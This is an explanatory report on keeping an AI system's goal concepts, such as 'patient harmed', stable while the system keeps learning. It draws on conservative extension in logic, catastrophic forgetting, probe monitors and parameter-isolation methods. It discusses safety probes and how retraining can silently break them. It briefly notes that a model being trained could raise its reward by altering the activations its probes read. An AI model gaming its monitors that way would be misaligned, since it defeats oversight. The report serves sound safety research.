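# Conservative extension as a way to keep an AI system's goal concepts stable while it learns

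## Goal concepts in a network that keeps learning

A goal concept is the internal representation that an AI system's goal, reward or safety rule refers to. If engineers tell a system to avoid harming patients, the system has to represent both patients and harm internally, and the rule is only as good as those representations. Modern AI systems mostly acquire such concepts through training, and developers usually keep training the systems afterwards, which can shift or break the concepts. One proposed remedy borrows from logic the idea of conservative extension, which means adding to a theory without making anything new provable in its old vocabulary. For a learning system, this would mean adding new capacity while leaving everything already there intact.

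Value specification means stating what a system should aim at in a form the system can use. In an ordinary computer program, this can be easy in principle. For example, a programmer can write a rule that refers to the table of patients in a hospital database, and that table stays the same until somebody edits it, but a neural network has no such table for a rule to refer to.

A hospital might use an assistant built on a language model to summarise notes, draft medication orders and answer questions from the wards. Its developers give it one overriding rule, to avoid harming patients, but they don't define "patient". Training on a huge amount of text, some of it clinical, has left the model with some internal pattern that tends to appear when the text concerns a patient. A year later the hospital opens a home-monitoring service, and the developers train the assistant further on the service's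 records. This training may well change the pattern that the rule depends on, even though the developers leave the rule itself unchanged.

### From weights to readouts

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that only training changes. Its intermediate results, called activations, are computed anew for every input. The calculation runs in layers, each of which uses its own weights to combine the activations it receives and passes on the result. The hospital assistant therefore has the same weights all day but different activations for every note.

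Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, the residual stream. Layers communicate through this stream, which does no processing itself. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can use different parts of it without interfering with each other. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

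A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. This pattern often seems to be simple. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which looks for unsafe behaviour by AI agents in their activations, relies on the linear representation hypothesis, according to which many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and a concept is more strongly present the further the activations extend in its direction. The hypothesis may not hold for any particular concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes components, such as a single neuron, which anyone can point to in the architecture, from features, which are "hypotheses about variables used by the model". The hospital assistant certainly has a residual stream, which is a component, but its developers have to find out whether it has a direction for "patient harmed".

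They would find out by training a probe, a small classifier that detects a concept from activations. The usual workflow, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) sets out, starts with labelled examples: say, a few thousand drafted orders that a pharmacist has marked as harmful or harmless. The developers run these through the network with its weights frozen, record the activations at various layers, and fit a classifier to the recordings. The residual stream has become the standard place to do this, according to *Undercurrent* (2026). In the linear case the whole probe is one list of numbers *u* and a constant *c*, and its score for activations *x* is

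σ(*u* · *x* + *c*)

where *u* · *x* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If a drafted order scores above some threshold, say 0.9, the assistant holds it for a human to check.

Companies already run monitors like this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and this work informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. The best probes judged requests about as well as a full language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the network has to compute the activations anyway. But the probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Medical probes seem to have a similar problem. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and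 Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that linear probes could flag a medical model's errors within one dataset, but did not yet transfer well enough between collections of questions to serve as a safety check on their own. Only the inputs changed in these studies. When a network keeps learning, changes in the network itself can also make probes less reliable.

A readout is any later part that uses a representation, such as a probe, a further layer or a reward head. Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a network that they have fitted to human judgements of which answers are better. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the reward model's last step as *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the final residual stream, *w* is a fixed list of weights for its entries, *b* is a constant, and the resulting number *r* is the reward. The hospital raters' judgements about harm can reach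 the assistant only through *r*.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per layer component. Nadaf tested whether the largest contributors also have the largest causal effect on the reward in two widely used reward models, by swapping components' activations between preferred and rejected answers and measuring the change in reward. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and its causal effect was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other. This method therefore doesn't give developers a short list of components to protect, and such a list may not exist.

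Developers can also use a probe directly as the reward, so that the goal literally refers to an internal representation. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used this method to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma 3. Probes judged whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn a doubtful claim, and training rewarded high scores. With the probes also monitoring its output, the trained system made 58% fewer false claims. Most of the reduction came from the monitoring and the corrections it triggered, and 10 percentage points came from the model's own improvement. The researchers computed the reward on a frozen copy of the original network, so the model being trained could not raise its score by altering the activations that the probes used.

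A rule written in plain English has the same problems. The words "avoid harming patients" enter the network as tokens and can affect its behaviour only through activations and the layers that use them.

### Why later training disturbs earlier learning

Developers train a network by choosing a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples, and running an algorithm that nudges each weight in whichever direction lowers it. If all the examples concern home monitoring, the loss doesn't measure how well the network handles medication on the wards, so a weight that matters for ward medication will still move if moving it helps with home monitoring. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives this as the reason that networks abruptly lose an old task when they learn a new one.

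A neural network can quickly lose what it has learned when it is trained on something new. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment in which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add one to a digit (1+1 up to 9+1, and 1+2 up to 1+9) until it got them all right, then began teaching it the sums that add two. Its accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new ones, and to 1% after five more. After fifteen rounds, it got none of them right. McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic because people forget much more gradually. Researchers had expected only mild loss. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts a 1986 guess by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues that the many small updates would mostly cancel out in their effect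 on earlier tasks.

French attributes the problem to a single set of shared weights, but this sharing also lets a network generalise. The assistant can apply what it learned about similar drugs to one it has rarely seen because it uses the same weights for all of them.

Further training can damage a goal concept in a way that ordinary performance tests would miss. Suppose it changes the activations for some harmful order from *h* to *h* + *d*. An unchanged reward head with weights *w* then gives the same order a reward that differs by *w* · *d*, unless *d* is at right angles to *w*. Elhage and colleagues point out a more extreme possibility. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that connects to it to match, and get a network that behaves identically. Suppose the developers saved a probe before the rotation that gives weight 1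 to the first entry of a two-number stream and 0 to the second. If harm used to appear as (3, 0), the probe's raw score was 3. After a quarter turn, harm appears as (0, 3) and the score is 0, though the assistant's answers are the same, word for word. Real training won't perform an exact rotation, but the example shows that a network can keep all its skills while a stored probe stops detecting its concept.

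Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, tried to measure how much of real forgetting is a broken link of this sort and how much is true loss. They trained language models on a series of classification tasks. With plain sequential training, average accuracy across the tasks ended at 11%, compared with 96% when the models trained on all the tasks together. When they then froze everything except the output head and retrained it, accuracy rose to 75%. So roughly three quarters of the gap came from a head that no longer matched the layers beneath it. Retraining the head could not repair the remaining loss, which ranged from almost nothing on one benchmark to about 44 points on another. For methods that already included some protection for old tasks, retraining the head recovered 96–99% of the gap.

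*A Deafening Silence* (2026) also found much of the damage near the output. It froze different parts of language models in turn and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new data. Output embeddings are the lists of numbers that a model uses to turn its final activations into words. If the home-monitoring records hardly ever mention newborns, the output embeddings of words for newborns would be the first place to look for forgetting.

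Readouts are small, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) lists among their advantages that they take little compute to retrain and are easy to place on top of a base model that keeps changing. I think fitting a new probe can work if the harm concept moves, but Kim and colleagues could retrain the head only because they had labelled examples of the old tasks. The hospital would need its pharmacist's labels again. It would also have to notice that the old probe had failed, and trust that the new probe had found the same concept and not a similar one.

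### Replay, and two ways of going on

The most widely used defence against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples, or imitations of them, into the new training data. The loss becomes the new loss plus λ times the loss on old material, where λ sets how much the old material counts, so a change that ruins the network's handling of ward medication now raises the loss. Van de Ven and colleagues note that a network that forgets task A while learning task B can often learn both if the examples are interleaved, which means it had enough capacity for both.

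A model can generate the old examples itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a small language model on addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000, in that order. Under ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. They then froze a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks. Mixing these into the training data eliminated the forgetting. But a model's capacity eventually runs out. A model with 6 million parameters that had already trained on 100 billion tokens could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, with or without replay. Large models can need only modest amounts of old data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, report that a share of 5–15% in the new mix consistently preserved general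 abilities, though the best share varied.

Replay protects performance only on the examples in the mix. If the hospital's old examples contain no order for a pregnant patient, nothing in the loss keeps the assistant's handling of such orders from changing, let alone the activations behind it.

Replay belongs to a family of methods that let all the weights move and try to steer where they go. Further training in which every parameter may change is full fine-tuning. Kirkpatrick and colleagues offered a version with springs, elastic weight consolidation. To the loss on the new task they add a penalty

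Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − aᵢ)²

where θᵢ is a weight's current value, aᵢ is its value after the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. Important weights get stiff springs and unimportant ones can move almost freely. When the researchers used equally stiff springs everywhere, the network held on to much more of the old task but could not learn the new one properly. This tension between keeping and learning has a name, the stability–plasticity dilemma, and every method here has to settle it somehow.

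The alternative, additive learning, puts new knowledge into added or reserved parameters and keeps the old ones fixed. Chen and colleagues describe one such system, LLaMA Pro, whose developers inserted new layers into an existing language model and trained only those. Van de Ven and colleagues observe that the extreme case is a separate network for each task, which eliminates forgetting but also prevents one task from helping another. Practical designs instead share the old parts across tasks and add new ones, and these designs resemble conservative extension in logic.

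For the hospital, the additive route leaves the weights behind "patient" exactly as they were on the day the pharmacist's labels went in, and gives home monitoring its own weights. This may not preserve what the earlier representations mean, because a concept depends on activations and on how later parts of the network use them, and new layers may add their output to the same residual stream that the harm probe uses. Even if the meaning is preserved, the assistant formed its idea of a patient from ward records, before anyone in the hospital had thought about people at home with a sensor on their wrist. Preserving that idea could either help or hinder the people who have to specify what the assistant should value.

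## Conservative extension in logic and four tests for a network

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. Suppose a hospital's records system has a theory with one axiom, "every patient is a person", so its whole vocabulary is "patient" and "person". Somebody then defines an inpatient as a patient who occupies a bed. The enlarged theory has new consequences, such as "every inpatient is a person", but all of them involve the new terms. Nothing new follows about patients and persons alone, so the enlarged theory is a conservative extension of the old one.

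Suppose instead that we add two axioms, "every person is registered" and "everything registered is a patient". Together they imply that every person is a patient. This statement uses only the old vocabulary, but the old theory didn't imply it, so the extension is not conservative. If the hospital has a rule that protects patients, the rule now also covers visitors and nurses, even though the old axiom is unchanged and still true.

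Each new axiom is conservative on its own. The hospital could satisfy "every person is registered" by registering everybody, and "everything registered is a patient" by registering only patients. Two people could therefore each check their own axiom against the original theory and find nothing wrong, yet the extension with both axioms would not be conservative, even though neither person edited the original theory.

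### Statements and models

Logicians define conservative extension in two ways, by statements and by models. Both definitions compare an old theory, T₁, with an enlarged theory, T₂, that contains every axiom of T₁. Under the first definition, T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if every statement in T₁'s vocabulary that follows from T₂ already follows from T₁.

A model of a theory is a possible situation in which all its axioms hold. It consists of some things and, for each term, a list of the things the term applies to. In terms of models, T₂ is a conservative extension of T₁ if one can turn every model of T₁ into a model of T₂ just by deciding what the new terms apply to, without adding or removing things or changing the old lists. The definition of "inpatient" meets this condition because in any situation one can list the patients who occupy beds. The axioms about registration fail it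 in a situation with one patient, Ana, and one visitor, Ben. Ben has to be on the list of registered things because he is a person, but he can't be on it because he is not a patient.

An extension that is conservative by models is also conservative by statements. Suppose T₂ implies some statement in the old vocabulary. Any model of T₁ can be extended to a model of T₂, where the statement must be true. The statement contains only old terms, and their lists have not changed, so it was true in the original model too. The statement is therefore true in every model of T₁, which means T₁ already implied it.

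The converse fails, because a language can be too weak to describe what the new axioms rule out. Botoeva, Konev and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Inseparability and Conservative Extensions of Description Logic Ontologies*, adapted here to wards and nurses. The old axiom says that every ward has at least two nurses. The new one says that every ward has a senior nurse and a nurse who is not senior. The old axiom allows three nurses to cover three wards, with a different pair on each. The new axiom rules this out, because at least two of the three nurses must be both senior or both not senior, and those two share a ward. But the language in the example can only count the nurses on a ward and cannot express that two wards share a nurse. The new axiom therefore implies no new statements about wards and nurses alone, and the extension counts as conservative by statements.

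If we judge by statements, whether an addition is conservative also depends on the language. If the old axiom had only required every ward to have a nurse, the same addition would imply that every ward has at least two. That is a new consequence if the language can express "at least two", but otherwise the addition is conservative.

The model version has a more important advantage for a system that keeps learning. An extension that passes the test by models stays conservative whatever anyone adds later, as long as the later axioms share only the old vocabulary with it. An extension that is conservative only by statements can still cause trouble later, as Botoeva and colleagues show with an example of this form. A theory has the terms "patient" and "registered" but no axioms. Somebody adds "every patient wears a sensor" and "no sensor is registered", which is conservative by statements. If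 somebody then adds "everything is registered", there can be no sensors, and therefore no patients. That last axiom uses only an old term and would have been harmless without the sensor axioms. The extension fails the test by models at the first step, because the sensor axioms already rule out a situation in which there is a patient and everything is registered.

### Testing an ontology for damage

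Description logics are languages for writing ontologies, which are formal accounts of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. The healthcare ontology SNOMED CT has more than 300,000 concept names. Botoeva and colleagues note that someone who adds 50 names to it wants the meaning of unrelated terms to stay the same. Importing an ontology carries a similar risk. A team that borrows medical terms to describe research projects may write axioms that have unexpected consequences for the medical terms.

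Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, proposed conservative extension as the test for this. They also wanted the test to produce a witness, a description that something could satisfy before the change but nothing can satisfy after it. In the registration example, the witness is "person who is not a patient". In one of their own examples, an ontology describes a web service that takes an integer and an array as inputs. The developer adds that the service also takes a user ID, and that user IDs are neither integers nor arrays. The witness is a version of the service whose inputs are all integers or arrays, which only the old ontology allows.

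The developer may have wanted that. Ghilardi and colleagues accept that some non-conservative changes are intended, so they let developers protect part of the vocabulary and leave the rest free to change. People who specify goals would want a similar option, since they care about "patient" and "harm" and not about every term in the system. Selective protection is harder to check, however. If developers protect the whole old vocabulary, checking time grows exponentially with the size of the old ontology and double exponentially with the size of the addition. If they protect only part of it, checking time can grow double exponentially with the size of the old ontology, even when the addition is one fixed, tiny axiom.

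Botoeva and colleagues report that the test by statements takes exponential time in the worst case for EL, a simple description logic built on "and" and "has some", and double exponential time for ALC, which also has "not" and "or". For a problem of size 10, 2¹⁰ is about a thousand, while 2 to the power of 2¹⁰ has 309 digits. In ALC even the smallest witness can be triple exponential in length. Lutz, Walther and Wolter (2007) found in *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* that the test stays in the same complexity class when ALC gains the ability to count and to reverse relations. If the language can also name particular individuals, the problem becomes undecidable, which means that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Adding only names to ALC raises the time to triple exponential or worse, according to a table in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*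 (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025). The test by models is undecidable even in EL.

Many real ontologies avoid the worst cases. SNOMED CT is close to an acyclic EL ontology, in which no term has two definitions and no chain of definitions leads back to its start. An algorithm can run the test by statements on such ontologies in polynomial time. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter present a tool that finds where the consequences of two versions of such an ontology differ, and they tried it on versions of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology.

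When developers can't run the exact test, they use a weaker or stricter one. *A semantic approach to mapping the Provenance Ontology to Basic Formal Ontology* (2024) connects two ontologies in a language for which the exact problem is undecidable. The paper checks only whether the connection changes which terms in each ontology fall under which others, so it could miss other unwanted changes.

A stricter test, called locality, checks whether each added axiom would be true, whatever the old terms mean, if every new term applied to nothing. The definition of "inpatient" passes because both sides of it are empty when there are no beds or inpatients. "Every person is registered" fails because, if nothing were registered, it would be true only if there were no persons. If every added axiom passes, the extension is conservative. But some harmless axioms fail, such as one that introduces "client"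 as a synonym for "patient".

Locality has a semantic version, which needs a reasoning program, and a faster syntactic version, which checks only the axiom's form. *Syntactic vs. Semantic Locality* (Del Vescovo, Klinov and colleagues, 2012) compared the two on 156 real ontologies and found no difference in 151, so using the syntactic version loses very little. The experiment didn't measure how many harmless axioms both versions reject.

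### Extending values to new concepts

Conservative extension is about what follows from what, and a goal also needs values. In 2015 the mathematician Sarah Constantin proposed a similar principle for them. An agent, in her account, describes the world with a network of concepts, and each situation activates some of these. A lion a few yards away activates "lion", "tan" and "danger", for instance. The agent assigns each concept a value and scores a situation by multiplying values by activations and adding up the results:

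score = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + … + Vₙfₙ

Here Vᵢ is the value of concept i and fᵢ is how active it is. Constantin proposed that when the agent acquires new concepts, the function that computes values should extend to them and keep the same values on the old ones. If an agent goes from three concepts to five, dropping the two new ones should give back exactly the values it had before. She also wanted the agent's best decision to remain the best when one translates the new values back into the old concepts.

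One of her examples is a statistical model that predicts students' exam scores from facts about them and is judged by its sum of squared errors, which should be as small as possible. Adding a variable can improve the model by that standard. If a penalty on the variable's coefficient is added too, the standard changes, and a model that improves by the new standard may be worse by the old one.

An AI system's decisions can change even if its old values stay the same. Suppose the hospital assistant gives "patient treated" a value of 4 and "patient harmed" a value of −10. A safe draft order fully activates only "treated" and scores 4. A risky one also activates "harmed" at 0.5, so it scores 4 − 5 = −1, and the assistant picks the safe order. The assistant then learns the concept "bed freed", with a value of 6, and only the risky order frees a bed. The risky order now scores −1 + 6 = 5, so the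 assistant picks it over the safe one, although the values of "treated" and "harmed" haven't changed.

Constantin did not prove any results about when an agent could meet both demands. She wrote that the statements still needed to be made precise and that she had not yet formulated a conjecture. She suspected a connection with the Hahn–Banach theorem, which extends certain linear functions from part of a space to the whole of it, and she left open whether a neural network could implement this kind of learner. With a finite list of concepts, some extension always exists, because the new entries can be given any numbers. Finding numbers that the people who specified the old values would accept is much harder. The proposal is clearest when the old concepts survive as a subset of the new ones. Other methods are needed when a new theory replaces the old one instead of extending it.

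### Four tests

A neural network lacks two features that make conservative extension work in logic. One is a boundary between old and new vocabulary. A language model accepts any text, so the hospital assistant would have given some response to any home-monitoring record even before it trained on them. If it had to keep its old response to every possible text, it could not learn anything. So the developers have to choose which inputs count as old, for example the notes and questions from the wards.

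Networks also lack monotonicity, the property of first-order logic that a new axiom never removes a conclusion. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr contrast this with logic programming, where adding knowledge can overturn earlier inferences. Networks are more like logic programs in this respect, since an added layer can cancel an old answer as easily as it can produce a new one.

No single property of a network corresponds to conservative extension, so it helps to separate four properties. This division was made for this report and is not standard in logic or machine learning.

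| Test | What has to hold | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight preservation | The old parameters are unchanged | Compare the stored numbers before and after training |
| Activation preservation | Old inputs still produce the old internal activations | Run ward notes through both networks and compare the activations |
| Output preservation | The whole system still gives the old answers on old inputs | Compare the orders that each version drafts and holds |
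| Reference preservation | The concept still picks out what its specifiers meant, including in new cases | Have the pharmacist judge fresh cases, some of them from patients at home |

Weight preservation does not imply activation preservation. Suppose an old unit doubles its input, so that an input of 3 gives an activation of 6. The developers add a unit that feeds a second copy of the input into the old one. The old unit now receives 6 and its activation is 12, though its weight is still 2. If nothing new feeds into the old units, their activations stay the same, because the first old layer receives the same input as before and passes the same output to the next layer, and so on through the network. This makes a frozen network with new parts beside it the nearest analogue of conservative extension. Developers can check the wiring without running the network, much as syntactic locality looks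 only at the form of an axiom. The check rejects some harmless additions, such as a new unit that feeds into old ones but contributes zero on every old input.

Activations can also stay the same when the weights change. Suppose an old unit computes *h* = 2*x*₁ + *w* *x*₂, where *x*₂ comes from a home sensor and is 0 in every ward note. If training moves *w* from 0 to −5, the activation stays the same on every ward note. But for a patient at home with *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, *h* falls from 6 to 1, which no comparison on ward notes would detect.

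Preserving an internal activation isn't enough to preserve the answer. Suppose the assistant holds an order for a human to check whenever its final score is above 5, and that score initially equals *h*, the activation of a harm unit. For one dangerous order, *h* is 6, so the assistant holds it. A new module then leaves *h* unchanged but subtracts 4 from the final score, so the score drops to 2 and the order goes through. A probe on *h* would still detect the harm. The old answer is guaranteed to stay the same only if an unchanged readout computes it from preserved activations alone. The new module then needs its own output, and something has to decide which output the assistant uses.

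Identical answers don't show that the activations are the same, either, as in the earlier example of a rotated residual stream. More ordinary changes can also go unnoticed because answers are coarse. If the score for a dangerous order falls from 6 to 5.1, the assistant still holds the order, but a small further drop would let it through.

A network can pass the tests for weights, activations and outputs and still fail the test for reference. Suppose the assistant learned to recognise patients by their bed numbers, which every patient on the wards has. The developers freeze the whole network and add new parts that never affect the old answers. The concept of a patient works as it did before, but it misses patients at home, who have no bed numbers. The same problem exists in logic, where "Every patient is a person" stays true if somebody reads "patient" as "nurse", and neither definition of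 conservative extension determines which reading the specifiers had in mind. Preserving the old answers would be enough if they were all correct and the old inputs covered every kind of case that could come up, but a hospital that opens a new service can't assume this.

Reference preservation can require an old answer to change. Suppose the assistant treated a mother and her newborn as one patient because they shared a record number, and so let through an order for a dose that was safe for her but dangerous for the baby. The developers always meant newborns to count as patients. Training that corrects the mistake brings the concept closer to what they meant, but it fails the output preservation test because the assistant now holds an order it used to let through.

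## Frozen columns and reserved weights

In *Progressive Neural Networks* (2016), Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind built networks in which the old part stays frozen and new parts take input from it but send nothing back. A progressive network starts as one ordinary network, called a column, that its developers train on a first task. For a second task, they freeze that column and add another beside it with random initial weights. At the hospital, the assistant that learned from ward notes would be the first column, and the second would learn home monitoring.

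Each layer of a new column receives the activations of the previous layer in its own column and in every older column. Layer *i* of column *k* computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σⱼ Uᵢ⁽ᵏʲ⁾ hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾)

where *h* stands for activations, *W* for the column's own weights and *U* for the weights on the lateral connections from older columns. The sum runs over all columns *j* older than *k*, and *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a harm unit in the old column has an activation of 6 and a unit in the new column has an activation of 2. The next layer of the new column might weight them by 0.5 and −1, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. Training on home monitoring can change both weights, but it can't change the 6.

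No column comes before the first, so for *k* = 1 the sum is empty and the equation is that of the original network. The first column's weights are frozen and it receives nothing from the new column, so its activations and output stay the same on every input, including home-monitoring records it has never seen. If the hospital keeps its harm probe on the first column, the probe will score any text as it did before the new service opened. The design therefore passes the tests for weight preservation and activation preservation.

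Output preservation depends on which column produces the output. Rusu and colleagues note that someone has to specify which task the network is doing. This is easy with video games, but a patient on a ward may also wear a home sensor. If the assistant sends that patient's order to the new column, the guarantee about the old column doesn't apply. The network may not learn to sort such cases itself. Lesort (2020), in *Continual Learning*, notes that methods that add or protect parts of a network can fail to learn the difference between data from separate learning episodes. Replay has an advantage because it trains the network on old and new data together.

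Progressive networks also grow quickly because every new column connects to all the older ones. In the basic design, the number of parameters increases with the square of the number of columns. Ten columns, for example, have 45 pairs to connect. Rusu and colleagues compressed the lateral activations with a small extra layer, and they found that later columns used less of their new capacity and a smaller share of the old features. They suggested that developers could prune much of the network, but left this to future work.

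### Progressive networks on three sets of games

Rusu and colleagues tested the design with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The first set of tasks was variants of the game Pong, with added noise, different backgrounds, a changed scale or a flipped screen. In the second set, the network learned each of 12 Atari games after learning one to three others. The third set, Labyrinth, had 3D mazes where the player collects good items, such as apples, and avoids bad ones, such as lemons.

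The researchers averaged the score over all of training, so faster learning raised it. They divided this average by the score of a fresh network trained only on the target game. The table gives the results as percentages, with means first and medians in brackets.

| Method | Pong variants | Atari | Labyrinth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh network, target game only | 100 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 (100) |
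| Old network, only the output layer trained | 35 (7) | 41 (21) | 88 (85) |
| Full fine-tuning | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first random and frozen | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222 (183) | 140 (111) | not tested |
| Progressive network, four columns | not tested | 141 (116) | not tested |

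Progressive networks learned new games at least about as well as full fine-tuning did, without losing the old ones. Their lead was clearest on Pong, though some of the gain there probably came from extra capacity rather than old knowledge, since even a random frozen column raised the score to 134%. On Labyrinth, the mean of 491% must come from a few mazes, because the median was only 115%, close to the 112% for full fine-tuning.

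Training only the output layer usually did worse than training from scratch. Rusu and colleagues explain the Labyrinth result by noting that the items to collect and avoid change from maze to maze, so the network needs new visual features to recognise them. A hospital that froze all the old layers and fitted only a new readout for home monitoring could have the same problem, because no readout can recover what matters about the new patients if the old layers don't represent it.

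The researchers also measured how much a trained network relied on each column by calculating how strongly its choice of action responded to small changes in the activations at each layer, and working out each column's share. Adding noise to the activations and measuring the drop in score gave similar results. A network that moved from ordinary Pong to a horizontally flipped version reused its old visual layers but largely relearned the layer that turns vision into decisions. A network that moved from ordinary to noisy Pong had to relearn some basic vision, probably because the old filter could not handle noise. When a network moved from noisy to ordinary Pong, all of its vision carried over.

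A unit that learned to represent harm from tidy ward notes might fail on messy readings from a home sensor, and freezing it would preserve the failure.

On Atari, transfer was worst when the new column relied completely on the old columns' visual features and learned none of its own, and best when it added new features to the old ones. Across 72 networks with three columns, the most successful fell between heavy reliance on old features and heavy reliance on new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that transfer may be poor because the old features lead training quickly to a mediocre solution, or because they are good enough that the system stops exploring. A column that learns well will often develop features of its own, and the design doesn't make its decisions depend on the old goal concept.

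### Reserving weights inside one network

Parameter isolation avoids the growth in size by reserving separate weights for separate tasks inside one network. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, started with a network that sorted photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They set the smallest half of the weights in each layer to zero, retrained the rest to recover the lost accuracy, and froze them. Then they trained the zeroed weights on a new task while the frozen ones stayed in use. They pruned, retrained and froze the new task's weights in the same way, and repeated the cycle for each further task. A mask records which weights each task uses. To return to an old task, the system switches off every weight trained for later tasks, which restores the earlier network exactly.

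The first round of pruning raised the error on ImageNet from 28.42% to 29.33%. The error then stayed the same as Mallya and Lazebnik added tasks on birds, cars and flowers. It reached 39.23% with a method that let all the weights change and only encouraged the network to keep its old responses. PackNet also learned the new tasks well. When the researchers pruned three quarters of the weights in each round, the error on cars was 15.75%, compared with 13.97% for a separate network and 56.42% for a new output layer on the old network.

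But free weights run out. If each task keeps half of the weights still free, the free share falls from 50% after one task to about 3% after five. Mallya and Lazebnik let later tasks keep only a quarter, so the supply lasts longer, but the error still depended on the order of the tasks. The error on cars was 16.00% when cars were the first new task and 19.91% when they were the third.

PackNet's guarantee is also narrower than a progressive network's, because PackNet reserves individual weights and lets new weights feed into old units. In the earlier example, a new weight on a home sensor's input cut a harm unit's activation from 6 to 1. With PackNet, the unit's activation would still be 6 under the ward mask, but 1 under the home mask. A probe on this unit is therefore reliable only under the ward mask, so the hospital would have to run each home record twice, once under each mask, to check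 it against the old concept.

Mallya and Lazebnik also tried reserving whole filters, the image network's equivalent of units, and cutting the connections from new filters to old ones. One pass could then serve every task, as in a progressive network. But they could not prune more than about 30% of the filters without substantially harming the first task, which left room for only one more task. The error on cars was 34.78%, compared with 13.97% when they reserved individual weights and added only cars.

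Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, had the network learn its masks during training. Each task gives every unit a value between 0 and 1, which multiplies the unit's output, and training pushes these values towards the extremes. When a new task tries to change the weight between units *i* and *j*, the method multiplies the change by

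1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest values that any earlier task gave the two units. If both are 1, the weight stays fixed. If one is 0.99, the weight can still move at 1% of the normal rate, so the protection is not quite exact. A weight from an unused unit into an old one can move freely. It does no harm to the old task only because the old mask silences the unused unit. As with PackNet, then, the old activations return only with the old mask.

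Serrà and colleagues compared methods on eight image collections in random order, giving each method 7.1 million parameters. On their scale, which they call the forgetting ratio, 0 means doing as well as a network trained on all the tasks together, and −1 means guessing. After eight tasks, plain training scored −0.66, elastic weight consolidation −0.25, progressive networks −0.11 and the learned masks −0.06. Progressive networks can't forget, so their shortfall came from learning less well, because a fixed number of parameters had to be divided among the columns in advance.

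*AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods with hard masks perform well while the network has spare capacity, then deteriorate drastically on long sequences of tasks. It instead allows small changes to old tasks' weights, which works better than strict masks on long sequences. Under this method, the protection of a goal concept weakens as the system learns more.

### Freezing part of a transformer

A frozen part is harder to isolate in a language model because all the layers share the residual stream. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, distinguishes a frozen part that trainable parts can't reach from one that still receives their output. In an image network, the connections from the trainable parts into the frozen part can be cut. When Aguilar did this with 70% of the units frozen, the best choice of units to freeze kept 57% accuracy on the old task, while gentle training of the whole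 network kept 33%.

Cutting the connections does some damage, though, because the frozen units had relied on some of them. With only 40% of the units frozen, the isolated part kept 19%, which is worse than gentle training. A progressive network avoids this problem because its old column never had any connections from the new one.

In a transformer, a frozen unit usually reads from a residual stream that trainable parts still add to, so its input can change. Aguilar taught the language model Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts at a learning rate high enough to stress its old abilities, which were measured by its worst score on three multiple-choice tests where guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 58%, and full fine-tuning reduced this to 26%. Freezing all the attention weights, which move information between tokens, gave 36%. Also freezing a well-chosen 35% of the weights in the other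 main part of each layer raised the score to about 50%. The model learned about 99% of the new facts in each case, so freezing preserved more of its old ability with almost no loss of new learning, but some old ability was still lost. Developers who wanted a progressive network's guarantee would have to give the new parts their own residual stream.

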